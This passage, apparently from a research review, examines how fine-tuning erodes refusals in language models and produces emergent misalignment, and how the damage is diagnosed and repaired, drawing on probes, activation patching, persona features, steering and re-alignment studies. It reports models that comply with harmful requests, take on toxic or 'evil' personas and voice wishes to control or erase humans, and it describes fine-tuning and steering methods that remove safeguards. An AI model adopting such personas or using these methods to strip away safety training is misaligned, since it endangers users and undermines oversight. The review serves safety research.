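A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means the recipient has the donor's margin. Patching deeper layers had a larger effect. At the final layer, the original model's state restored 96.9% of the lost margin, and the reverse patch made the original model's margin negative. Guo and colleagues conclude that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the lost refusals.

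The 96.9% figure cannot support that conclusion. After the final layer, the model only normalises the state and converts it into logits, so a patch there supplies a nearly finished answer and would restore the margin wherever the damage was. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn more generally, in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, that a state copied from a late layer already contains what all the earlier layers computed in the clean run.

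The weaker effect of earlier patches is better evidence, since it suggests that the damaged late layers could not turn a clean state into a refusal. But Guo and colleagues replaced the state at only one position, so the later layers could still use the damaged model's states for the words of the request. This might have weakened an early patch even if those layers were undamaged.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, avoided this by replacing one layer's whole state, both for the prompt and for every token of the answer. They took the number of refusals restored by patching the last layer as the most that patching could restore. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching around layer 15 of 32 restored half as many. Most of the upper half of the damaged model could therefore still produce refusals when it received a clean state. They fine-tuned their models on harmful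 examples with LoRA, so the damage may be in a different place than in Guo and colleagues' models. Still, a model can evidently lose refusals without a late-layer fault.

### Whether the model still registers harm

Cao and colleagues measured the distinction between harmful and harmless requests more directly in the 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models. They used linear probes, which are weighted sums of the numbers in a model's internal state, with the weights chosen so that harmful requests score high and harmless ones low. They fitted the probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. This tests whether the distinction is still represented in the same way, which a newly fitted probe would not show, since it could find the distinction in a new form.

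They read the internal state at two positions: the last token of the request, and the last of the fixed formatting tokens between the request and the answer. At the first position, the probes worked as well as they had before fine-tuning. In every fine-tuned version, a randomly chosen harmful request had at least a 99.87% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen harmless one. This includes a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

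Just before the answer, however, weakened refusal went with a smaller gap between the two groups. Cao and colleagues measured the gap between the groups' average scores, relative to the spread within each group. Where fine-tuning had weakened refusal by at least 10 percentage points, the median version kept only 0.38 of the original gap, compared with 0.87 where refusal had held up. Harmful requests had moved toward the harmless side, and those the model went on to answer had moved furthest.

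Two requests to one fine-tuned Llama show this. Their scores are on a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. The score of a request for tools to scrape email addresses, measured just before the answer, fell from 0.65 to 0.01 after fine-tuning, and the model complied. The score of a request about stealing personal information stayed near 1, and the model refused. Neither score fell when measured at the end of the request.

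These results are much stronger evidence than the logit lens that the model still registers harm, but they fit less well with a fault confined to the final layer. The versions with weakened refusal began to differ from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, and in five of the eight models the difference was visible by the halfway point. Cao and colleagues' data fit better with a broader change in the middle and late layers, which could still include a particularly large change at the end.

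The near-perfect scores somewhat overstate how well the probes recognise harmful requests, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and a probe could partly rely on style. On requests from other collections, where refusal had weakened, the gap shrank to a median of 0.84 of its original size at the end of the request and to 0.46 just before the answer. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, and they did not test whether the surviving signal can restore refusal.

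### What was there before safety training

Even if a fine-tuned model still distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts, that ability may not come from safety training. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 base models with their post-trained counterparts. Probes could already separate harmful from harmless prompts in the base models, and post-training did not systematically improve this separation. In all 18 pairs, however, post-training widened the gap between how strongly the feed-forward blocks favoured refusal words on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. The median share of this gap that came from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%.

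Those findings broadly support Guo and colleagues' view that safety training mainly builds a late link from harm to refusal. Lee and colleagues found that three base models separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as their safety-trained counterparts did, scoring 0.907–0.944 against 0.946–0.976 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A damaged model that still separates them may therefore have kept only an ability it had before safety training. To show that some of the intended behaviour also survived, researchers need evidence about the link from harm to refusal.

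### Ten examples and a fixed opening

Guo and colleagues' recovery experiments are the best candidates for such evidence. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0% in both model families. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

The 5,000-example result is less impressive for the fully fine-tuned models. After the repair, the two Llama versions with extra safety training scored only 28–33% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%. They refused harmful requests again but had lost most of their useful knowledge. The versions trained with LoRA had kept far more of their ability, and the repair barely affected it.

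Ten examples can hardly teach a model which requests are harmful across the eleven categories in HEx-PHI, so the model must already have been able to distinguish them. But base models can do this too, so the ability doesn't show that the original link between recognizing harm and refusing survived. The examples might have revived that link, or they might have taught a new, shallow rule, such as opening with an apology whenever a request looks dangerous.

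*Safety at One Shot* reports results consistent with the repair adding a new push toward refusal. Mistral-7B originally complied with 23.6% of harmful requests. Harmful fine-tuning raised this to 98.5%, and training on a single refusal then lowered it to 16.4%. If the repair had only uncovered the old behaviour, the rate should have returned to about 23.6%. Qwen2.5-7B also ended below its starting point, at 10.0% against 12.1%, though that is a difference of only about seven requests. These results don't rule out that the old link survived, because one refusal could both revive and strengthen it.

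A model that follows a shallow rule for refusal should also refuse harmless requests that merely sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes these mistakes to safety training that ties refusal to both harmless and harmful wording. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) adds that formulaic openings can make a model more sensitive to superficial cues.

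The effect can be large when a model learns refusal from scratch. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained base models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals, and the models then refused more than 20% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Guo and colleagues checked their repaired models' usefulness with multiple-choice and yes/no questions, which would not reveal this problem. Giving the same ten examples to an instruction-following model that has never had safety training would be a more decisive test. If that model needed many more examples to reach 0%, the damaged model must have kept something from its earlier training.

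The fixed-opening test involves no training. Guo and colleagues made two damaged Llama models begin their answers with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". The attack success rate fell from 85.70% to 34.85% in the model with 256 safety examples and from 59.60% to 2.12% in the model with 10,000. They reason that a fixed phrase adds no knowledge about safety, so whatever produced the rest of the refusal must have survived the fine-tuning.

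The refusal signal that survives fine-tuning could come from pre-training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) began the responses of base models, which had no safety training, with fixed phrases. Beginning with "I apologize" cut harmful answers from 68.6% to 14.4% in Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 14.1% in Gemma-7B. People who start by apologising seldom go on to do what was asked, and base models learn this pattern from ordinary text. The phrase can therefore produce refusals in a model that never had the intended behaviour, so getting refusals this way from a model damaged by fine-tuning does not show that the behaviour survived.

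Guo and colleagues' two models had the same origin, harmless training and opening, yet about 41% of the harmful compliance remained in one and under 4% in the other. The obvious difference is their safety training, so some effect of the larger dataset probably outlasted the damage. That effect may have been narrow, because GPT-4o wrote the dataset's refusals, and if many of them began with "I'm sorry", the model may mainly have retained a tendency to finish that sentence. This is one comparison within one model family, but it is better evidence of retained safety training than the drop in either model alone.

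### Harmful training and broader values

Guo and colleagues studied refusal after benign fine-tuning in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so their results do not establish that a model keeps as much of its refusal signal after deliberate harmful training. When Lee and colleagues trained six models on 100 harmful examples each, an unchanged probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, with ranking scores from 0.750 to 0.995. But the probe's outputs had shifted so far that its original cut-off was right at most 60% of the time in 49 of 72 measurements. Lee and colleagues used different prompts and probes from Cao and colleagues, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

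A surviving refusal signal also doesn't imply that honesty or concern for the user has survived. A refusal responds to a recognisable kind of request and often begins with a stock phrase, so a few examples or two fixed words can restore it, whereas good advice to a bored or unhappy user has no stock opening. Emergent misalignment can also leave refusals in place, so working refusals are poor evidence that the rest of the assistant persona is intact.

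## Whether harmful training suppresses, erodes or breaks the assistant persona

Researchers explain emergent misalignment in three ways, each with different consequences for recovery. The first is that harmful training suppresses the assistant persona by strengthening another character learned in pre-training. A small intervention should then bring the assistant back, although the other character would also remain available. The second is that training erodes the persona, so that the model loses its post-training and falls back toward the base model. A repair would then have to teach the lost behaviour again. The third is that training breaks the model's ability to keep any character distinct and consistent. Further training on good answers might then improve the average answer but leave the assistant's behaviour unpredictable.

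### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the fullest statement of the suppression account. A network has to predict what particular people would write in order to predict text well, so in pre-training it learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Post-training refines one of these, the assistant. Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would respond to the prompt that way, and they expect training to make the assistant more like that character. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's code is unlikely to be a competent and honest helper, so training on such code should make the assistant more malicious in general.

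This reasoning has the form of Bayes' rule. Let $M$ be a malicious character and $H$ an honest one. An answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ changes the odds between them as follows:

$$\frac{P(M \mid x, y)}{P(H \mid x, y)} = \frac{P(y \mid x, M)}{P(y \mid x, H)} \times \frac{P(M \mid x)}{P(H \mid x)}$$

In an invented example, the honest character starts out a million times as likely as the malicious one, and a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as an honest one to write a given piece of insecure code. Six independent examples would make the two characters equally likely. If the user has asked for insecure code for a security class, both characters would write it, so the ratio of ten falls to about 1 and the odds barely change. This matches GPT-4o's result with the educational data. Gradient descent doesn't literally perform this calculation, and the real experiment used thousands of examples,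 so the formula is a guide to the direction of the change but not its speed.

### The toxic persona feature

The best-known evidence for suppression comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after harmful training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each internal state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, in this case one of 2.1 million features. They trained it on activity from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model as the model processed pre-training text. The texts that activate a feature most strongly often suggest what it represents.

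Wang and colleagues put 44 questions to the original and damaged models and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen. They then tested the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of a feature's direction in the model's internal state while the model answers. They looked for features that made the original model misbehave when added and made damaged models behave when subtracted, with no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The strongest of the ten they kept was the toxic persona feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the damaged models.

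The other nine features suggest the damaged model has taken on a mixture of characters. Several concern sarcasm, including one that activates on long satirical passages of bad advice. Adding the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, whereas adding a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Fine-tuning on different harmful datasets activated different mixtures of these features.

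Wang and colleagues also made OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini misaligned by using reinforcement learning to reward bad answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than a written example of how to be malicious. They take the resulting misalignment as a sign that training draws on something already in the model. The misaligned model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned adopting another persona, such as a "bad boy".

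The steering result also holds outside OpenAI's models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran a similar comparison on four open models. Steering with single features raised the misalignment rate of well-behaved models to up to 62% and lowered the rate of damaged models almost to its original level. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

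Wang and colleagues made their dictionary from the base model, so it can describe a change only in terms of features the base model already had. If harmful training had created a new feature, it would show up as a mixture of old features or not at all. Marks and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that features that survive from pre-training may be easier to interpret than newer ones. If so, current methods would make the persona selection model look better than it is.

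### Adding the assistant back

Training on bad advice also weakens some features. In *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), OpenAI looked for the GPT-4o features whose activity had fallen most. Many of those that could restore good behaviour respond to answers in question-and-answer text or to practical advice. The one that fell most, which OpenAI calls the assistant persona feature, is particularly active at the marker that opens each assistant reply. Adding it back lowered the misalignment score to below 1% in all the damaged models, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent.

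Subtracting assistant features from the original model had a weaker effect. Many of the features that best restored good behaviour caused little misalignment when the researchers subtracted them. OpenAI concludes that the toxic persona features drive misalignment and the assistant features protect against it. This is some evidence against the view that harmful training only erodes the assistant persona, since weakening the assistant does not seem to be enough to make a model malicious.

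It is less clear whether the assistant persona survived. The good answers show that the later layers still respond to the feature when it is added from outside. The base model's later layers might respond the same way, because the feature comes from the base model's dictionary and is active on instructional web pages. Adding the feature to the base model would show how much of the recovered behaviour depends on post-training.

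Aneja, Mittal and colleagues also found, in *Intrinsic Guardrails*, that a damaged model keeps much of its internal organisation. They located directions for many personality traits, such as the Big Five traits from psychology, and report that the relationships between these directions stayed highly stable after harmful fine-tuning. Directions from the original model could also control damaged models without adjustment. Amplifying the directions for social valence (roughly, whether a trait is good or bad toward others) reduced misalignment to below 3%, while removing them raised it above 40%.

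One of the directions whose removal made behaviour worse is called "Evil". This direction probably runs from evil to kind, so if the assistant sits at the kind end, removing the whole direction also removes whatever kept it there. Aneja and colleagues conclude that harmful training does not overwrite the model's representation of personality. That is encouraging for repair, but a base model may have the same representation, as it may with the surviving signal of harm.

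### A persona subspace found before the damage

Wang and colleagues chose their features by looking at damaged models, whereas Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, identified the relevant directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model read the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The words were identical, so the difference in the model's internal state reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Repeating this for many responses in each of four subject areas gave four main directions per area, which together form a subspace. The subspaces for different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

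He then removed the persona subspace from the model's internal states or added it to them, and compared the effects with those of a random subspace or direction.

| Intervention | Persona subspace | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Removed throughout harmful training | Misalignment rate of 0.0% instead of 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Added to the original model | Up to 45.4% | No misalignment |
| Removed from an already damaged model | Misalignment 36% lower | 1.6% higher |

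The prevention result is weaker evidence than it looks, because with the subspace removed the model did not learn the narrow bad advice either. Nadaf acknowledges that he may have removed its ability to represent any bad character. The result for the already damaged model matters more for recovery. Removing the subspace left nearly two thirds of the misalignment, but should have eliminated it if the misalignment were simply this one persona. Either the damaged model has other ways to misbehave, or removing the subspace is less effective after the harmful training.

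Nadaf extracted the subspace from a model that had already been post-trained, so the subspace may not date from pre-training. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, provide some evidence that such a direction can arise before post-training. They took a persona direction from one version of Qwen2.5-32B and added it to another model that shared only its pre-training. This made 2.83% of the answers misaligned, a small effect that shared post-training cannot explain. They also found that whether harmful training uses the direction depends on the fine-tuning method, so suppression may not explain every case even within one model family.

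### Falling back toward the base model

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* interprets the same behaviour as a loss of the effects of post-training. It compares the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with the original assistant and a version damaged by training on insecure code. One test adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens to measure how likely each model is to produce that answer. The base and damaged models gave very similar probabilities to an answer in which the assistant wishes it could kill dangerous humans, and the original assistant gave it a much lower one. After the words "I wish I could", the original assistant favoured continuations such as "help", while the base and damaged models also gave some probability to "control" and "erase".

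These examples are suggestive, but the averages over 400 answers per dataset in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* show the same pattern for harmless text. The table also gives entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

| Answers | Log-probability (original / damaged / base) | Entropy (original / damaged / base) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | −123.9 / −81.9 / −95.3 | 1.11 / 1.38 / 1.98 |
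| True answers (TruthfulQA) | −77.5 / −33.9 / −43.1 | 1.14 / 1.40 / 2.19 |
| Openly harmful answers | −235.3 / −164.7 / −171.2 | 1.14 / 1.25 / 1.48 |
| Subtly toxic answers | −187.1 / −100.9 / −115.2 | 1.30 / 1.60 / 2.11 |

The original model assigns lower probability than the base model does to both insults and true statements about watermelon seeds. Post-training gives a model a narrow style, which makes most text written by others less likely, and further training seems to have loosened that style. This loosening need not involve malice. The entropy figures also fit poorly with a return to the base model, because the damaged model's entropy is closer to the original model's than to the base model's in all nine datasets in the study.

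The internal evidence is also ambiguous. The study defines an "alignment direction" at each layer as the average difference between the original model's state and the base model's. In early layers the damaged model stays close to the original, but from about layer 30 it drifts toward the base. This measures movement only along the line between the two models, so a damaged model that had moved somewhere quite different could still appear to be partway back to the base model. The comparison also lacks a model trained on secure code, which might have drifted in the same way without becoming misaligned.

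### Lowered inhibitions

The LessWrong post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* gives a less technical version of the erosion account. After GPT-4o was retrained on the insecure code and asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it said it would make kindness mandatory and build a network of empathy centres. When a user who described herself as a devout Muslim asked about God, it answered as though it were Muslim too. The post suggests that fine-tuning had broken the model's "superego", the layers of training that make a text predictor polite and impartial, and that the model was now writing more like the people in its pre-training data.

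They tested this by collecting 100 answers from each model to prompts about religion and drunkenness, and asking the unmodified GPT-4o how likely each answer was to have been written by a human. It rated the damaged model's answers as far more likely to be human-written. But GPT-4o was judging how much the answers differed from its own style, and a model can lose that style without going back to behaving like the base model.

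Owain Evans, who co-wrote the original insecure-code study, objected in a reply that the relevant comparison is with the models trained on secure and educational code. Those models had also become less coherent than GPT-4o, without becoming broadly misaligned. If they sounded as human as the insecure-code models, lowered inhibitions could not explain the malice. The hypothesis's proponents themselves mention other results that it doesn't explain, such as the misalignment that follows training on numbers with sinister associations, like 666.

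### Elasticity

A more general argument for erosion is that post-training is always at a disadvantage to pre-training because it uses so much less data. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls a model elastic if a little further training can return it to the behaviour it had before post-training. Elasticity in this sense moves a model towards its pre-trained behaviour and away from the intended behaviour, so it does not help a damaged assistant recover.

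They compare the model to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on the pair stretches the weaker spring more. Here the stiffness of each spring is the size of a dataset, $|D_i|$, and its extension is the change $\Delta_i$ in the KL divergence between the model's output and that dataset:

$$|D_{\text{pre-training}}| \, \Delta_{\text{pre-training}} \approx |D_{\text{post-training}}| \, \Delta_{\text{post-training}}$$

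If there were 10,000 times as much pre-training data as post-training data, a disturbance would move the model 10,000 times as far from its post-training data as from its pre-training data. The derivation treats the model as a program that compresses all the datasets together. Real fine-tuning happens later and usually doesn't include the earlier training data, so the exact ratio shouldn't be taken literally.

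In experiments, Ji and colleagues found that performance under further training fell quickly at first, then much more slowly once the model was near its pre-trained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pre-training data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) highlights a counterintuitive part of the theory called rebound, in which more deeply aligned models revert faster because they have been stretched further. Guo and colleagues' results on lost refusals only partly support this, because 256 extra safety examples made Llama's refusals more fragile but 10,000 made them less fragile.

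Elasticity plausibly explains why post-training is fragile, and it fits the loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning. On its own, it explains emergent misalignment poorly. Fine-tuning on secure code also disturbs the model, and the theory gives no obvious reason why the model stays well behaved after that but not after fine-tuning on insecure code.

### Characters that lose their consistency

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful training damages the mechanisms a model uses to represent characters in general. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models, each before and after fine-tuning on insecure or secure code. Every model played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. As each character, it rated 30 items from a moral questionnaire from 0 to 5, answering each item ten times.

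Let $\mu_{pq}$ be character $p$'s average rating on question $q$, and $\sigma_{pq}$ the standard deviation over the ten repetitions. The two main measures are susceptibility $S$, which is higher when characters differ more from one another, and robustness $R$, which is higher when a character repeats its own answers:

$$S = \operatorname*{mean}_{q}\left[\operatorname*{SD}_{p}(\mu_{pq})\right], \qquad R = \frac{1}{\operatorname*{mean}_{p,q}(\sigma_{pq})}$$

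After training on insecure code, susceptibility rose by 70% on average and robustness fell by 75%. The characters had also become more extreme. In GPT-4o, the share of ratings at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, and to 48% after training on secure code.

The fall in robustness means that a character's repeated answers varied about four times as much as before. But secure code also lowered robustness, by 60%, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning of any kind. The two kinds of training differed more clearly in the size of the swings. When a character's answers varied, they usually moved by a single point after secure-code training, but often by two or more after insecure-code training. In GPT-4o, 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question had answers at least four points apart after insecure-code training, compared with 2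 after secure-code training and none in the original model.

Three other harmful datasets had a similar but weaker effect on two Qwen models, raising susceptibility by 4–16%. Several of those increases were small compared with their margins of error. With GPT-4o, a personality questionnaire gave much the same result as the moral one.

General loss of ability does not seem to be the cause. None of the four models showed a statistically detectable drop on MMLU, and the damaged GPT-4o got all 300 answers right in a simple task of looking up numbers in a table. Both tests are easier than staying in character, so they rule out only fairly broad damage.

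The rise in susceptibility is an odd sign of breakdown, because it means that the characters' average ratings had moved further apart. It could equally reflect a tendency to exaggerate, which would fit the sarcastic personas that Wang and colleagues found. The damaged models' answers without a role to play are stronger evidence of breakdown. Most of these models rated nearly all the moral values highly, whereas the original models gave low ratings to care and fairness when they played toxic characters. If harmful training had simply selected one of those characters, the ratings should have been similar.

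Costa and Vicente also looked inside Qwen3-235B as it read descriptions of 1,000 characters. They measured how many directions its internal states varied along, using the participation ratio, where each $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one direction:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Ten equal variances give a ratio of 10. Moving every character the same distance toward villainy leaves the ratio unchanged. At the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower in the damaged model than in the original, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after secure-code training. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference from secure-code training was only half a percentage point.

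They interpret this as a loss of distinctions between characters, but the ratio can fall without that loss. If one of the ten equal variances quadruples and the rest stay the same, the ratio drops from 10 to about 6.8. Harmful training could do this by making some characters much more toxic than others. The fall would then be a side effect of a strengthened toxic persona. The measurement also comes from one training run per dataset.

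### Where the accounts differ

Steering gives the clearest reason to reject erosion as a complete explanation. Vetter and colleagues and Nadaf each made a well-behaved model malicious by adding a persona direction without changing its weights, so the model lost none of its post-training. Misalignment can therefore arise without erosion, though this doesn't show that harmful fine-tuning always produces it this way. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature had become more active in their damaged models and that subtracting it helped, so fine-tuning probably often does produce misalignment this way.

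The educational-code control should also favour suppression, since only that account gives the user's reason for wanting the code a central role. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* reports that identical insecure code produced opposing weight updates depending on whether the request was educational, which looks more like an inference about character than simple erosion. However, part of that opposition comes from the method, because the study first subtracted the average update, and with two groups of equal size this always leaves their averages pointing in opposite directions.

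Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs on Qwen2.5-14B are harder to reconcile with the persona selection model. The educational version of the insecure code produced misalignment rates of 4.5–8.0%, compared with 1.8–5.2% for the ordinary version. At the first training step, the ordinary version pushed the model further toward misaligned answers than the educational version did, but the difference was only 7% of the push they shared, and harmless chat data pushed it further than either. Any effect of the user's stated intent on Qwen2.5-14B was small.

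GPT-4o's quick return to good behaviour suggests that harmful training suppressed its assistant persona without removing it. But a model that had reverted completely to its base state might also seem to recover quickly, since Marks and colleagues describe how developers can turn even a base model into a rudimentary assistant by putting fourteen sample conversations in its prompt. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to give the same short repair to the base model.

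The accounts are largely compatible. Harmful training strengthens villainous features and weakens assistant features in the same model, and the weakening could reasonably count as erosion. Aneja and colleagues' finding of stable personality representations is also compatible with Costa and Vicente's lower participation ratio, which is a small change concentrated near the output. The balance probably varies between models. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o's coherence score fell only from 99.5 to 95.8, as one would expect if another coherent character had taken over. Qwen3.5's fell from 96.7 to 42.5, and training on secure code alone lowered it to 76.7, so a large part of its damage was more general.

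If the breakdown account is right, a repaired model could give good answers again while its characters remain inconsistent, and the misalignment rate would not detect this. Costa and Vicente did not try to repair their models, so it is unknown whether consistency returns along with good answers. Training on secure code, which OpenAI used to restore GPT-4o, made characters less consistent in all four of Costa and Vicente's models. However, they used thousands of examples and OpenAI used only 120, so OpenAI's repair may have reduced consistency only a little. Repeating the questionnaire before and after re-alignment would show whether repair restores consistency.

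## Restoring behaviour by further training

Later work on re-alignment usually starts from a repair by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI. They took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on good answers for 35 steps of four examples each, which is 140 examples, although the paper gives the total as 120. In one run the good answers were secure code, the same field as the harmful training. In the other they were correct health advice.

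Training on secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer, and training on health advice reduced it to 0.5%. By this measure, about a fiftieth as much data as had caused the misalignment was enough to remove nearly all of it, and the good data did not have to be about programming.

The strict measure used here makes the repair look somewhat better than it is. It covers 44 questions and counts an answer against the model only if the answer shows malice or promotes something illegal or unethical. When the model refuses, goes off topic, writes nonsense or gives an obviously satirical reply, the researchers discard the answer and sample another. A model that had moved from threats to sarcasm could therefore score as well as one that had recovered.

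The repair was slower on a broader set of 179 prompts, where some misbehaviour was still above the baseline after 180 steps of training on secure code. The baseline was a GPT-4o trained only on secure code, because any fine-tuning, good or bad, made some scores worse, including hallucination. A model that returned to this baseline would therefore still hallucinate more than the original GPT-4o.

### What the health advice left behind

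Fine-tuning on insecure code trains GPT-4o in at least two behaviours, leaving security holes in programs and acting maliciously in general. Further training on secure code counters both, while training on health advice counters only the general malice. After repair, the model trained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the model trained on secure code. Its toxic persona feature had weakened but was still more active than in the original GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues suggest that repair within the same field reverses more of the harmful training, while repair in another field mainly suppresses its spread.

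Another of their measurements suggests why training on correct health advice should help a model damaged by training on insecure code. When they added the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o, without training it, the model assigned higher probability to all the wrong advice in their datasets and lower probability to nearly all the correct advice. Fine-tuning makes the training answers more likely, so training on wrong advice on any subject should strengthen this direction, and training on correct advice on almost any subject should weaken it. A few training steps that weaken it would improve the model's answers on every subject. However, correct health advice doesn't directly train the model to stop writing code with security holes.

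This account is plausible, but the difference between the two repairs is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Secure code trains the model on exactly what the insecure-code test measures, so it should do better on that test under any theory. It may also have done better by adding a habit of writing secure code without removing what the model had learned from insecure code, which would be suppression too. The remaining activity of the toxic persona feature is better evidence, and so is Dubiński and colleagues' finding that, after training on 10,000 examples of harmless chat, some misbehaviour remained on prompts resembling the insecure code.

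### Forty examples and a difference in length

Whereas Wang and colleagues repaired their model once, Rao and colleagues tested whether a model could go back and forth between harmful and intended behaviour, and whether its training history changed how easily it moved. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. Some runs went from risky answers to safe ones and back to risky ones, and others went from safe to risky to safe. They used LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32, and asked the model the usual eight questions at intervals.

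In the runs that began with risky answers, 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model and protect it against a second round of training on risky answers. The gradients, which determine how far each step moves the weights, were also smaller during the safe phases. This may mean that good behaviour was easier to learn.

The resistance to relapse disappeared once Rao and colleagues matched the length of the safe answers, which had been much longer, to that of the risky ones. It is harder to tell how much this weakens the case for rapid repair, because they describe the result in two ways. In the abstract, they write that rapid re-alignment largely disappears once the lengths match. In the results section, they mainly report that a re-aligned model can relapse, which is a different finding. Their caption to the one graph with length-matched data even describes "a trend of re-alignment soon after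 data normalization". They don't say in the text how many length-matched examples the repair needed, so there is nothing to compare with the original 40. The experiment supports the conclusion that the resistance to relapse came from the length of the answers, and it is a good reason not to rely on the figure of 40, but it doesn't establish that repair with matched answers is slow.

The length of the safe answers could matter simply because longer answers give the model more text to learn from. For example, 40 safe answers of 300 tokens would contain as much text as 120 risky answers of 100 tokens. Long answers may also teach a thorough style that makes a curt malicious reply unlikely, whether or not the model's character has changed. Length could also explain the smaller gradients, since averaging the loss over more tokens tends to smooth them.

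In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), Llama-3.1 went through five rounds of misalignment and re-alignment. Both used the same dataset of preferred and rejected answers, with the preferences reversed for the repair. Each round of harmful training left the model slightly less unsafe than the previous round had, and each repair left it slightly less safe, so the scores converged. With a different repair dataset, the first repair lowered the unsafety score from 0.74 to 0.63, but in later rounds the score settled at about 0.77 and neither kind of training changed it much. The model's general usefulness also declined modestly. Developers therefore can't assume that a repair will work as well the second time.

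### Does it matter what the good answers contain?

If health advice can repair damage from code, perhaps almost any text can. In *Reproduction, Extension & Mitigations*, a LessWrong post, Tennant, Timm and colleagues damaged Llama-3.1-8B by training it on 2,752 pieces of dangerous medical advice. The model then said, among other things, that Mickey Mouse wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. To repair it, they trained it for four passes on questions and answers drawn from optimistic essays about AI, such as Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. They reasoned that a model learns how an AI behaves partly from what people write about AI, so hopeful writing might make it behave better.

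The misalignment rate on the eight questions fell to about its original level. A reader commented that the experiment lacked a control, because fine-tuning on general text unrelated to AI might have worked just as well by making the model forget its harmful training. One of the post's results supports this objection. The model's factual errors, such as those about who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, also returned to their original level, and optimistic text about AI is unlikely to have corrected them.

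Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, ran something close to the missing control. He damaged Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, then continued training on 1,712 examples of one of three kinds. The table gives the results for 56 open questions and for a separate set of medical questions, where a judge model scored answer quality from 0 to 100.

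| Further training after the damage | Misalignment rate | Quality of medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | about 22 |
| Corrected answers to the original medical questions | 2.4% | 75 |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% | 73 |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% | about 60 |
| Original model, for comparison | about 0.5% | 85.5 |

Ordinary chat removed about half of the misalignment, so some recovery comes from further training on almost any decent data. The content also matters, because medical corrections removed much more, even though all three datasets had the same number of examples and roughly the same amount of answer text. The comparison may slightly understate what ordinary chat can do, because half of the damaging mixture was chat from the same collection and the damaged model had little left to learn from it.

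Long answers cannot explain the repair in this experiment, because Epifano had asked the model that wrote the corrections to keep each one within 25% of the length of the bad answer it replaced. However, the experiment used 1,712 examples, many more than 40, and the result doesn't show how quickly the model recovered.

The corrections reversed about 93% of the rise in misalignment but only about 83% of the decline in the quality of medical advice. A developer who checked only the open questions would miss that the model still gave noticeably worse medical advice than the original.

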